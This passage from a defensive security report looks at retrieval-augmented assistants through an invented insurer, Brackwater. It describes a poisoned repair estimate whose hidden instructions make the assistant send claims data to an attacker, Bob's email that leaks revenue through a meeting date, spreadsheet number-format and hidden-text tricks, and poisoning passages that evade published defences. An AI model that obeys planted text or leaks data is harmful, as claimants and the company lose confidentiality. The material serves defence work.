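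The best version of the learned filter was right 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a plain filter that matched the user's role to the document's labels. On the F1 score, which combines how often a filter's blocks are correct with how many forbidden requests it catches, the learned filter scored 0.89 and the plain one 0.93. These scores understate the gap, because the learned filter missed about 9% of the 261 requests it should have blocked and the plain one missed about 2%. A filter that refused every request would have been right 67% of the time. The plain filter's score also fell when the model answered from its own knowledge of a famous game, which couldn't happen with Brackwater's private claims. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the gap may be too wide for highly regulated data.

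The survey's other results support the same conclusion, but Liu and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the field's successes. Of the 26 studies that measured access, 96% reported an improvement, and across all 118 studies, inventors almost always tested their own defences.

### The confused deputy

At Brackwater, the search ran with the system's broad access rights instead of the handler's narrow ones. This made the search service a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An ordinary question about back injuries would have been enough to retrieve material the handler had no right to see.

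The model is David C's "inherently confusable" deputy, and planted text can always trick it. The search service is an ordinary deputy, and engineers know how to fix it. The application passes on the handler's identity, and the search uses her access rights. Okta describes a standard way to do this, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The application trades the handler's sign-in token for a new one that names her as the person served and the assistant as the party acting for her. The search then allows only what both she and the assistant may do.

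Suppose the handler can access home claims, the policy wiki and her own personnel record, while the assistant can access home claims, injury claims and the wiki. When the assistant searches on her behalf, it can retrieve only home claims and the wiki, because those are the only sources both can access.

This lets Brackwater trace a leak to the team responsible. The application team made the error if the application sent no identity, or sent its own instead of the handler's. If the application sent the right identity and the search ignored it, the platform team made the error. The pipeline still needs an account that can read every file so it can copy them at night, so the platform team also has to make sure that no user's question runs on that account.

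Checking authority once at the start of a session is not enough. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that software should check authority each time an agent calls a tool, because the person who made the request, the program that holds the credentials and the service that acts may all be different. Confirming that a request came from a genuine assistant doesn't establish that the assistant may take that action for that person. Arceo and Narsing add that a long conversation can carry forward passages from earlier turns, which nobody checks again.

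### When the permission itself is too wide

Suppose Brackwater builds all of this correctly, but a junior employee who asks about pay bands still receives figures from the directors' salary review because someone saved it in a folder that all staff can open. The pipeline copied that permission correctly, the application passed on the right identity, and the search returned a document the employee was allowed to read. This problem is called oversharing, where the permission at the source is wider than anyone intended.

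An employee who sees a file they shouldn't can't tell from the assistant's answer whether the cause is oversharing or a missing filter. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, cites a 2024 news report that customers had found that the company's Copilot assistant could let staff read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. To find the cause of such a complaint, the investigator asks the employee to open the file directly in the document store. If it opens, the permission is too wide and the data owner has to correct it. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the pipeline, the application or the search.

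The data owner remains responsible for a file's permissions, even when the application team's search returns a file that nobody would have gone looking for. An engineer who sees the label "all staff" can't tell whether the owner meant it, and an engineer who overrode labels by guesswork would be making the owner's decisions without the owner's knowledge. But an owner could fairly object that the file had sat in its folder for years without harm until the search exposed it. The application team therefore has good reason to warn owners before connecting their content and to give them time to check it.

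Labels can also go missing on the way to the index. The platform team's default then determines whether everyone can see the unlabelled documents (failing open) or no one can (failing closed). Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels from a test collection whose filter failed open, and models again copied protected text in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Failing closed avoids this, but users complain about missing documents, and the setting is easy to reverse quietly in response.

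Systems that follow links between passages need particular care because a search can start from a passage the user is allowed to read and reach one she isn't. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permission at every link, but Liu and colleagues note that such defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

### Seventeen hours

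Permissions also go out of date. Suppose Nadia, an invented employee, moves from Brackwater's injury claims department to sales at 09:00 on a Tuesday. The company now has permission-aware retrieval, which stores with each passage the names of the people who may open the original and refreshes those names at 02:00 every night.

| Time | Claims system | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 08:59 | Nadia can open injury files | Returns passages from injury files |
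| Tuesday 09:00 | Her access ends | Still returns them |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Refuses to open a file | Summarises the same file for her |
| Wednesday 02:00 | No change | Pipeline copies the new permissions |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Still refuses | New searches find no injury files, but her old chats keep the summaries |

The index was wrong for 17 hours, yet everyone involved can show that they did their job. The head of injury claims had the right permissions in place at 09:00, the platform team's copy ran on schedule, and the application team passed on Nadia's correct identity. The same delay can also block a colleague who gains access at 09:00, but that colleague will complain before lunch, whereas nobody complains about being able to read too much.

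The 17-hour delay comes from the schedule, so whoever approved the schedule is responsible for it. At Brackwater, an engineer picked 02:00 because the servers are quiet then, without asking how much harm a day-old permission could do. The head of injury claims could have answered that, but nobody told her there was a schedule. It would be sensible to make her accountable for setting the longest acceptable delay, and the platform team responsible for meeting it and telling her what a shorter one would cost. She might accept 17 hours for a list of approved garages but not for medical notes. If many owners share one index, the strictest owner's limit raises the cost for all of them, which is a reason to keep the most sensitive content in a separate index.

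The platform team can shorten the gap by copying more often. With a nightly copy, a change made between 09:00 and 17:00 waits between 9 and 17 hours, and an hourly copy would cut that to about an hour. Storing group names instead of people's names helps more in Nadia's case. If the passages carry the label "injury specialists" and the search looks up her current groups with each question, her move takes effect at 09:00. Arceo and Narsing's system also builds its filters from the user's current attributes. However, it relies on a document's ownership label never changing after ingestion, so it would not detect that the head of injury claims had withdrawn a single file from the whole group.

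A live check covers that case. The search filters with the stored labels first, then checks with the claims system whether the user may still open each of the few remaining passages. Few permissions change in a day, so the live check removes hardly any results, which mostly avoids the drawback of filtering after the search. The live check adds delay, however. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a single round trip to the authentication server took about 14 of the 19 extra milliseconds, and an old claims system might be far slower.

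Budigi and Sirigiri report a delay of zero because their database stores the documents, embeddings and permissions together and updates them in one operation. This closes a gap of 3.54 milliseconds between two stores, but Brackwater has a larger problem. Its permissions come from a claims system that somebody else built, and the pipeline would still have to fetch them.

Even a perfect refresh doesn't recall information the system has already sent out. *Always-On Agents* points out that removing a document from an index leaves traces in cached prompts and summaries. Liu and colleagues describe work showing that deleted embeddings can remain in an index until engineers rebuild it, and that someone with access to those embeddings can reconstruct text from them. The application team holds the chat histories and the platform team holds the index, so the head of injury claims has to ask both before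 she can say that Nadia's access has ended.

### An attack that stays within the user's rights

Suppose Brackwater had fixed everything above before the poisoned estimate arrived. The kitchen-floor handler is allowed to read the claims mailbox, so the search would still return the estimate. She is also allowed to read several thousand home claims, which contain addresses, bank details and the dates when houses stood empty. The hidden instructions could make the assistant collect these details and send them to the attacker's website. Every search would pass the permission check, because the handler is allowed to run it.

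Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted text borrowing the user's authority. A permission check can establish that the handler may read home claims, but not that a stranger's repair estimate should be able to start a search for those claims. They argue that each tool call needs to be checked for both, which requires recording where the text that prompted the call came from.

Two sources claim that access control stops prompt injection, but neither shows that it protects data the user is already allowed to open. Okta calls identity controls an effective check on indirect injection because the system never retrieves a document that the user may not open. That holds when the planted text is in such a document, but attackers put theirs in places that staff read every day. Arceo and Narsing report that none of 90 injection attempts got through their filter. In those attempts, the attacker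 was a user trying to reach another department's documents, which the filter is designed to block.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack that leaks data the user is allowed to read. Bob, an outsider, emails Alice to suggest a meeting. He hides an instruction in the message to look up Project X's revenue and propose the day of the month that matches the figure in millions. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. It searches her mailbox, finds that revenue is $7 million and writes, "Hi Bob, Sure, how about 7th May?" Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. An output filter that looks for confidential figures would find none. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the attack also works against CaMeL, which fixes the assistant's sequence of steps before the assistant reads any outside text, because looking things up and drafting a reply are what Alice asked for.

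They conclude that permission checks must cover everyone in the exchange. When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, the assistant may use only content that both of them can read. If Bob copies in Charlie, it must check Charlie's permissions too, and in a shared document it must check every reader's. When a passage fails the check, the assistant asks Alice for explicit consent or, if it sends messages without her review, leaves the passage out. The check is deterministic, so the same permissions always give the same answer, whereas detecting a malicious instruction only works with some probability. Bob doesn't have permission to read the revenue figures, so they fail the check whether or not his request is honest.

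The same rule applies when the model team trains a model. Bhatt and colleagues would let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. If Brackwater's model team trained a model on the injury claims, the facts would be in the model itself, where search filters don't apply. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning implements this part of the idea by looking for groups of people and documents in which every person may read every document. The trade-off is that a model for the whole company can learn only from documents the whole company may read.

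For retrieval, the paper argues from examples and does not measure how useful an assistant remains under the rule. It could become much less useful. Brackwater's assistant drafts letters to claimants, who have no accounts or permissions in any of its systems. Applied strictly, the rule would remove almost everything from the prompt except material that an owner has cleared for that claimant. Asking the handler for consent each time would keep the assistant useful, but people who see the same question forty times a day stop reading it. Instead, the head of claims would have to decide in advance what a claimant may be told and record it somewhere the software can check.

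The application team would also have new work. Only its code has the list of recipients, so it would have to send their identities along with the handler's. It would also have to treat every destination the application can send data to as a recipient. Bhatt and colleagues discuss emails and shared documents, but the attacker's web address at Brackwater was also a recipient, and it was not authorized to receive anyone's claim.

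## Who answers for the content and for the pipeline that carries it?

Read permissions settle who may see a document, but not whether an assistant should rely on it. Brackwater's poisoned estimate would have passed every permission check. Preventing the harm required deciding whether strangers' mail was a suitable source and checking what the pipeline extracted from the file. Data owners are mainly responsible for decisions about sources (content governance), while the platform team is mainly responsible for checking how text travels from the source to the prompt (pipeline integrity).

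### Approving, reviewing and retiring content

Someone has to approve a source for a particular use, decide who may write to it, review its documents periodically and retire outdated ones. Most companies do some of this for documents that people read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven states that information passes through in an AI system: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. According to the paper, traditional governance covers only the first.

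Suppose a 2023 page in Brackwater's policy wiki gives the payout limit for a flooded kitchen as £8,000. In 2025 the underwriting department publishes a new page that gives £5,000. Nobody deletes the old page, because the wiki's menu links to the new one and staff no longer see the old one. The assistant searches by meaning instead of using the menu, and the two pages mean almost the same thing, so a handler who asks about the limit may get either figure. The old page can lead to wrong letters from the day the application team connects the wiki to the assistant, even though the wiki's owner has done nothing new.

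The owner of a source may not know that it has been connected to the assistant, because the platform team can copy it using its own account. Her approval for keeping documents on the company's servers probably predates the assistant. One remedy is a register of sources. The platform team would connect a source only if the register named its owner, the application that will use it, what that application can do with the text, and the date of the next review. The owner's decision may depend on what the application can do. The head of claims might accept an assistant that summarises claims mail but refuse one that can also open web pages. If the application team adds web access later, it has to ask her again.

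A register can't make every source trustworthy. The head of claims can vouch for how her department runs the mailbox, but not for an estimate from someone she has never met. Web pages, support tickets and customer reviews have the same problem, and attackers can use them without breaking in. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* assumes an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access and plants text in these sources, which the system indexes.

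### Sorting sources by who can write to them

Nouyep and colleagues' threat catalogue distinguishes systems whose documents come from internal, authenticated or open sources. Of its 38 attacks, 16 enter where documents arrive, and 14 of those are poisoning attacks. The catalogue marks four poisoning risks as reduced for systems that take only internal documents, but makes no such reduction for open sources.

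Brackwater could turn this idea into rules for the assistant. In the illustration below, a source's level depends on who can write to it, and copying a document onto a company server doesn't raise its level.

| Level | Who can write | Brackwater example | What the assistant may do while such text is in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | Named editors, with a second person's approval | Payout rules in the policy wiki | State it as fact; use any tool the handler may use |
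| Internal | Any signed-in employee | Handlers' notes | Answer with a link to the note; open approved web addresses only |
| Known outsiders | Suppliers with accounts | Approved repairers' price lists | Quote it as the supplier's statement; make no web requests |
| Open | Anyone | Claims mailbox, the web | Quote it as the sender's claim; look up only the claim it belongs to; make no further web requests |

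The data owner would set the trust level, the platform team would store it with every passage, and the application team would write the code that limits the tools. When a prompt contains passages from several levels, the limits have to follow the lowest one, because text from a mailbox can influence what the model does with a wiki. This follows the privilege rule that David C cites.

Under these limits, the assistant would lose web access for many ordinary questions, because a question about kitchen floors, for example, brings up wiki pages and claimants' estimates together. The application team can reduce this problem by searching the wiki first, and the mailbox only when a handler asks about a particular claim.

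Telling the model which text ranks lowest and leaving the tools alone takes less work, but it is weaker. *A Layered Security Framework* ranked the text in the prompt by origin and screened users' questions and the model's answers. Together, the three measures cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 71.4% to 11.3% on models of the GPT-4o generation, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless cases.

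### What the text extractor passes on

The pipeline begins with a connector, a program that logs in to a source and copies documents from it. A connector can easily read more than anyone approved, for example when someone moves a folder of complaints into the claims mailbox. The platform team can catch this by comparing the locations the connector reads with those in the register.

Next, an extractor turns each file into plain text. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is an archive of many linked parts, and the extractor reads them differently from the program that displays the file to a person. For *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), Li analysed the code of ten widely used extractors and placed marked text in many locations to see which marks came out. Li found 19 kinds of location where at least one extractor passed on text that a person wouldn't see, and 12 where at least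 one dropped text that a person would see.

An extractor can also change the meaning of visible text. In Li's example, a budget spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it in thousands in Excel. A reviewer sees $1,000 and approves it, while common extractors give the model the stored number. Li tested this and four other tricks on four chat assistants and four coding agents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Each product was vulnerable to at least one. The number trick worked on all four chat assistants and three of the coding agents in at least nine of ten attempts.

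Scanners that look for planted instructions miss this attack because the file contains none. The clerk who files the document can't catch it either, because the file looks normal in Excel. The responsibility therefore falls to the platform team, which can compare the extracted text with what a person would see. Li built a tool that works out most of the visible text from the file's formatting rules in about half a millisecond, and sends doubtful cases to a slower program that displays the document. Having a model read pictures of every page would cost roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text.

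Rejecting every file with hidden content would block too many legitimate files. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) looked for ways of hiding content in 2,000 spreadsheets, 2,000 Word documents and 263 presentations. Five methods, including hidden columns and image descriptions, each appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of files of the relevant type. Sixteen others, including hidden sheets and number-format tricks, were rare enough that a pipeline could send those files to a person for review. For the common methods, the pipeline can remove the hidden text or label it as text a reader would not have seen.

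PDFs and web pages have similar gaps. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes attacks that alter a font so that the letters on the screen differ from those an extractor reads. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of 6,200 web pages, puts text in places like off-screen areas, image descriptions and invisible characters because text there commonly survives ingestion.

### Lost labels and direct writes to the index

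After extraction, the pipeline cuts the text into passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which long passages bury the relevant point and short ones break up the meaning. Cutting can also separate text from the words that show how far to trust it. If the words "claimant's own valuation" are on the first page of a letter and the prices are on the third, the pipeline may index the prices without that label. The pipeline should therefore attach the source, owner, trust level and date to every passage when it cuts the document, and refuse to index a passage without them. The platform team can test this by tracing randomly chosen passages back to their originals.

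Someone who can write to the index directly can bypass all of these checks. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks on knowledge graphs, stores of linked facts that AI agents consult. It lists the ingestion pipeline, direct administration and the software supply chain among the routes of attack, and notes that agents get the current data with no record of where each item came from. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes that the pipeline sign each embedding with a secret key, so that the search service could reject one that an attacker had inserted using a stolen database password. Signing doesn't help if the attacker also has the key, so the security staff should keep the key away from the database administrators. It also doesn't stop a poisoned document that came in through the mailbox, because the pipeline would sign its embeddings as usual.

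### Deletions and saved memory

A pipeline that looks for new and changed files each night won't detect a deleted one. Suppose the head of claims finds the poisoned estimate in May and deletes it from the mailbox. The index still holds its passages, and the assistant can go on retrieving them for months. The platform team can list the documents at the source and in the index, then remove any that appear only in the index. If the mailbox holds 40,000 documents and the index has 40,350 from it, at least 350 are leftovers. The team should send the result to the owner, because only she knows which deletions were urgent.

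Some assistants also save notes for later conversations. If Brackwater's did, the poisoned estimate could lead it to record that a certain repairer's invoices need no inspection. No data owner would have approved that note, no connector would have brought it in, and deleting the estimate wouldn't remove it.

Filtering notes by content when the assistant retrieves them isn't a reliable fix. *SMSR* (2026) offers a proof that such a filter can't guarantee safety against an attacker with unlimited attempts, assuming that fluent text exists close to any question's embedding. This worst-case proof doesn't show how often a typical attack would succeed. *SMSR* concludes that the system has to record a note's origin when it saves it. Even that may not be enough if an attacker can get a trusted component to rewrite the text. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) discusses a proof that checks on content or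 lineage fail against such rewriting, and that the origin has to stay bound to the text from the moment of writing.

A workable rule for Brackwater would be to give each note the lowest trust level of anything in the assistant's prompt when it wrote the note. The application team would have to apply the rule, since its code assembles the prompt. The team would also have to review and delete old notes, which have no other owner.

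### Poisoning experiments after PoisonedRAG

Researchers have studied attacks on document collections much more than ways to protect them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counted 64 papers that mainly present attacks, 42 of which start by planting content before retrieval. Of the 56 papers that mainly present defences, four protect the collection itself, and two of those only trace a bad answer back to the passages that caused it. Most defences act during or after the search.

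PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate dates from 2024 and came from an undefended system with older models. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested that attack and a new one of its own against eight defences. The tests used three open models and two collections of Wikipedia passages, one of 5.2 million and one of 2.7 million, with 100 questions for each collection. The attacker knew each question in advance, could add five passages for it, and couldn't see how the search ranked anything.

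PoisonedRAG's planted passages all make the same case in similar ways, so a defence can group them and discard the group. Chen, Wei and colleagues instead had a model write four passages in different styles, each with a different reason for the false answer. A fifth passage casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer, without naming that answer, and reports a later check that supports the false one. None of the passages contains instructions for the model that reads them. An attack counted as successful only if that model's answer contained the false claim and not the true one. The figures below are for the larger collection, averaged over the three models.

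| Defence | PoisonedRAG | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| Discard groups of similar passages, then have a model assess the rest | 2% | 29% |
| Discard groups of similar passages, then check for conflicts | 2% | 26% |
| Discard oddly worded passages and suspiciously close matches | 6% | 64% |
| Weigh passages against the model's own knowledge | 48% | 63% |
| Answer from passages separately, then combine | 68% | 70% |
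| Use a model trained to explain which passages help | 79% | 81% |
| Group passages and compare each pair | 92% | 91% |
| Keep the most reliable set of passages that agree | 93% | 92% |

Several defences did almost nothing, even against the old attack, possibly because the attacker planted five passages per question and the search returned five. The false passages could therefore fill the whole prompt, leaving no genuine text to contradict them. On the smaller collection, the new attack's average advantage over PoisonedRAG was about half as large. The researchers tested only small models and no commercial ones.

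The two defences that held up best discard groups of similar passages, but they may also discard genuine documents. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt the grouping stage of one of them and found that it wrongly rejected 24% of genuine documents across four test collections. Another published method, which looks for contradictions between passages, rejected 42%. At Brackwater, a filter that discards similar passages could hide genuine estimates from handlers because many flooded kitchens produce similar paperwork.

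Kumar and Sahaym also argue that many published defences look good because the poisoned passages used to test them were easy to spot. PoisonedRAG's software puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each poisoned passage. Of 21 published evaluations Kumar and Sahaym checked, at least eight used passages built that way, and five more used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. When they deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the search still returned 93% of them, but a published filter that had missed 19% now missed 76%. They also tried to build a better filter, but an attacker who knew how it worked got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it.

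Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how often the defence wrongly rejected genuine documents at the setting it would use. A platform team choosing a filter should ask the seller for that rate and how the seller made the poisoned documents. *RAGuard* (2026), for example, reports that no attack succeeded in any defended test on a standard set of questions. Its tests cover only false facts, assume that the correct document is also in the collection, and leave out attackers who flood the collection with irrelevant text. Kumar and Sahaym list it among the evaluations without a rejection rate.

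### What provenance and scanning miss

A provenance record shows where a document came from and who has changed it. A simple one lists the approved files with a hash for each. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter based on such a list on building regulations, and it was the most effective layer of defence in the study. The filter blocked every passage from an unlisted document. However, during indexing a model also wrote short descriptions of the things and relationships in each document, and the filter didn't cover those. Every attack that still succeeded came through the descriptions.

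The same gap let genuine text through. When the researchers added a real amendment but left it off the list, its wording still reached the prompt via the descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases they could measure. A provenance check therefore has to cover everything the pipeline makes from a document, including summaries and graphs. It also can't tell a forged amendment from a genuine one that nobody has registered yet. Someone who knows the regulations has to make that judgment, and at Brackwater that would be the data owner.

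Provenance records work best against outsiders. *RAGShield* (2026) describes a design for government systems that blocks documents without a valid signature. An insider can still sign a document with an altered figure, so the design also compares the figure with other sources. With *k* sources, it tolerates up to ⌊(*k* − 1)/2⌋ wrong ones, which means one out of three but none out of two. The formula holds only if the sources are independent and carry similar weight. If Brackwater's wiki and its letter templates both copied the payout limit from one spreadsheet, they count as one source.

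Content scanning can find invisible characters and familiar injection phrases, so it is worth running on open sources. But *RAGSentinel* (2026) notes that a defence that reads only the surface text relies on material the attacker controls. Fact-checking can also miss attacks, because a planted text can be accurate. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes attacks that select true facts to push answers towards one side, whereas most fact-checking defences assume that malicious text contains an error. A repairer could send Brackwater twenty genuine reports of a rival's failed jobs and none of its successful ones. Every report would pass a scanner, and the assistant might start advising handlers against the rival.

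### Linking threats to owners

A company can organise this work with the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, which records where each attack enters, which weakness it exploits, what it harms and which controls reduce the risk. The catalogue doesn't assign owners, but a company can add them. The table below takes four attacks from the catalogue and adds two columns for Brackwater.

| Attack | What it harms | Controls in the catalogue | Answers for the harm | Runs the main control |
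|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | Integrity of the documents | 11 | Owner of the source | Platform team |
| Indirect prompt injection | Integrity of the answer | 7 | Application team | Application team |
| Extracting private data | Confidentiality of the documents | 15 | Head of injury claims | Platform team |
| Finding out whether a document is in the collection | Confidentiality of that fact | 4 | Head of injury claims | Application team |

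The last attack matters because the mere presence of a file could reveal that a named person has made an injury claim.

Adding owners also exposes the five risks for which the catalogue lists no documented control, including contradictions between retrieved passages and subtle advertising planted in them. Brackwater has no control to assign to a team for these, but it can name the person who accepts each risk.

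The catalogue has limits as a planning tool. One researcher did the classification, and nobody has yet tested it with practitioners. It also treats attacks one at a time. The kitchen-floor attack combined three, so it would fall under three rows of the table, each with a different accountable person, and none of them would answer for the whole sequence.

### Malicious text from an approved source

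Suppose Brackwater has a complete register, the head of claims has approved the mailbox, and a poisoned estimate still reaches the index. She and the platform team could each reasonably argue that the other should answer for it.

The platform team would argue that it can't judge content, because it handles text from dozens of departments and doesn't know what a normal repair estimate looks like or whether an amended rule is genuine. The building regulations experiment supports this, since its filter depended on someone deciding which documents belonged on the list. If the team answered for everything it carried, it would have a strong reason to hold back anything unusual, and claimants would wait longer for their money.

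The head of claims would reply that she approved a mailbox for people to read. She can't see what the extractor passes to the model, and Li's results show that opening the file wouldn't have helped her. The platform team can also build one check that protects every source, so that each owner doesn't have to find her own way of inspecting files. The team's earlier objection, that deleting hidden text is tampering with evidence, applies to the original document. The pipeline can leave the original in the mailbox and remove the hidden text only from the indexed copy.

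The two positions conflict less if the company asks what each party could have found by doing its own job well:

- If the text was invisible to someone who opened the file, the platform team should answer for it. This is the case for the poisoned estimate, so the accountable party for removing hidden text in Brackwater's matrix should be the platform team.
- If the text was a visible error in a source the company controls, such as an old payout limit in the wiki, the data owner should answer for it.
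- If the text was a visible lie or instruction from a stranger, neither of them could reliably have caught it. The application team asked for the mailbox and chose what the assistant could do with it, so it should answer for tools that were too powerful for an open source. The head of claims shares in that only if someone told her about those tools when she approved the connection.

This split needs an agreed definition of "visible". Li notes that Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently, so a line the clerk never saw could appear on an investigator's screen. Brackwater would have to name one program, with its default settings, as the reference for what a person could have read, and the platform team would have to test its extractor against that program.

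## How do published responsibility models divide the work between supplier and customer?

The companies that sell Brackwater its AI model and computing share the security work with Brackwater's own teams. Suppliers and industry groups have published shared responsibility models, which are tables that split security duties between a supplier and its customer. Most adapt the one that cloud companies already used.

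### The cloud model

A cloud provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps one customer's systems apart from another's. Customers secure what they put there, including their data, accounts, settings and applications. The dividing line depends on what the customer rents:

- On raw infrastructure (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), the customer rents computers and runs everything on them.
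- On a managed platform (platform as a service, or PaaS), the provider also runs building blocks such as databases or language models, and the customer builds an application from them.
- With packaged software (software as a service, or SaaS), the provider runs the finished application, and the customer manages its own users, settings and data.

Brackwater rents its model as an online service and built the assistant itself, so for this system it is a managed-platform customer. If it had bought a finished claims assistant, it would be using packaged software.

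In all three cases, each party answers for what it controls. That works well for storage, because a customer's files rarely change how the provider's machines behave. At Brackwater, however, a document the customer brought in triggered a weakness in a model the provider had trained. Neither party controls the whole failure in such a case. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of models that companies rent as a service, points out that the customer's developers assemble the prompt, while the provider's model can't enforce boundaries inside it.

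Some suppliers define their responsibility narrowly. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from April 2026, describes how one company's researchers reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. Almost every supplier replied that it was responsible only for the model and that prompt injection was out of scope. The piece doesn't name the suppliers, so readers can't check its account against theirs.

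### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI system into platform, application and usage. The platform runs the model. The application takes the user's question, adds any outside text and sends the result to the model. Usage covers what staff do with the finished product. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security.

The platform and the application each need their own safety system. The platform's filters harmful inputs and outputs, while the application's inspects the content that goes into the prompt and the traffic to and from plugins and data connectors. Retrieved text falls under the application's system, so Brackwater would have to inspect it for its own assistant and Microsoft would have to inspect it for Copilot. Microsoft also sells a filtering service that customers can build into their applications.

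According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft runs the whole application for packaged products, including its plugins and safety systems. On a managed platform, customers own the application's design, prompts, safety systems and connections to business systems. In every case, customers control who has access and classify their data. Copilot retrieves only what the person asking already has permission to view, so the customer has to fix any oversharing.

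Even with packaged software, Microsoft expects customers to have people review the outputs. Human review is a weak control against hidden instructions, as Alice's reply to Bob showed.

Microsoft advises companies to start with packaged software and to move to a managed platform only when no packaged product meets their needs. Packaged software suits a company without security engineers because it leaves fewer controls to run, but the company can change only the settings that the supplier exposes. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells Copilot.

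### AWS's answer for Bedrock

AWS is more direct about Bedrock, its service for renting models. It secures the data centres and the Bedrock service, but says that "preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection lies with the customer". It supports this with a flawed comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection.

AWS does let customers attach a guardrail, a filter that tries to detect attacks, and for agents they can switch on a step in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe. That step and the advice to validate and clean input deal with what users type, so they do not address the Brackwater case, in which the claims handler typed an innocent question. AWS also does not say who is responsible for a weakness in the model itself, and refers customers to the model provider's documentation for guidance on particular models.

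AWS also has a scheme that sorts AI systems by how much of each one the customer built. Barking Iguana's *Deciding Which GenAI Security Controls Are Yours to Own*, a personal blog post written with help from a language model, describes its five scopes:

1. A public chatbot that staff use.
2. Business software with AI features, bought under a contract.
3. An application that the company built on somebody else's model.
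4. The same, with a model that the company has fine-tuned.
5. A model that the company trained from scratch.

A retrieval assistant on Bedrock belongs in scope 3. The supplier is responsible for the model's parameters and hosting, while the company is responsible for the prompts, the documents, the limits on what the search may return, the logs and the defence against instructions in retrieved text. According to the post, teams put this kind of system in the wrong scope more often than any other, because "managed service" sounds as if the supplier has dealt with security.

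The post also distinguishes between running a control and checking that someone else runs it, which the official models tend to blur. The two jobs need different evidence. The danger lies in controls that each party assumes the other is running, as happened with hidden text in Brackwater's claims mail. A scope determines only which controls belong to the company, not how strong they must be. An assistant that summarises meeting notes and one that reads out customers' account histories have the same list of controls, but the second needs much stronger versions of each.

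### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls

A more detailed approach is to assign each control separately, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, does in its AI Controls Matrix. The current version contains 247 controls in 18 domains, with information on who owns each one (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The five possible owners are the cloud provider, the model provider, the application provider, the AI customer and the "orchestrated service provider", which supplies the platforms that connect models to a company's systems. In the first version, some controls belonged to one party and others to several, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*.

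Two of the controls apply directly to planted text. Input validation means checking, filtering or blocking harmful input from any source, including data feeds. Prompt differentiation means giving the model a way to tell instructions from data, such as marking where each begins. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* assigns both controls to every provider role and requires the customer only to check the providers' work through audits or documentation.

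Brackwater is a customer because it buys its model, and an application provider because its application team built the assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) defines an application provider as a party that builds AI applications for end users, and makes it "responsible and accountable" for the controls in its own products. Brackwater could easily overlook this second role and follow only the customer's guidelines. It would then wait for a supplier to separate instructions from data in a prompt that its own code assembles.

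The guidelines also assign each of these controls to four roles without saying who is accountable if all four implement it badly. As worded, the prompt differentiation control requires the model to distinguish instructions from data "clearly", which no current model can guarantee. An auditor could confirm that Brackwater marks its retrieved passages and still learn little about whether the model treats those passages as data.

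The catalogue is most useful for questioning suppliers. A supplier can use its 320-item questionnaire to assess itself, or an outside assessor can use it. Bregkou describes two levels of assurance, a published self-assessment and certification by an independent auditor. For agents, the Cloud Security Alliance makes every party, including the customer, responsible for setting security boundaries based on people's roles and the sensitivity of the data.

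### CoSAI's layers and roles

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) starts from a rule the other models lack, that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open. The project's board approved the framework on 26 May 2026, and contributors and reviewers included employees of Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon and Anthropic. The framework is not a formal standard, and CoSAI cautions that it may not reflect every member's views.

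CoSAI's framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Compared with Microsoft's three, it adds the information layer for data and the model provider layer for how suppliers build models. It also extends the usage layer to cover the rules of regulated industries. CoSAI argues for using layers because the parts of an AI system depend on each other in the same way at every company, even though organisation charts differ.

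CoSAI then describes eight roles. The last column below adds the nearest match at Brackwater.

| Role | Layer | Main duties | At Brackwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system governance | Business and usage | Set acceptable levels of risk; keep a register of risks and their owners | Nobody before the attack |
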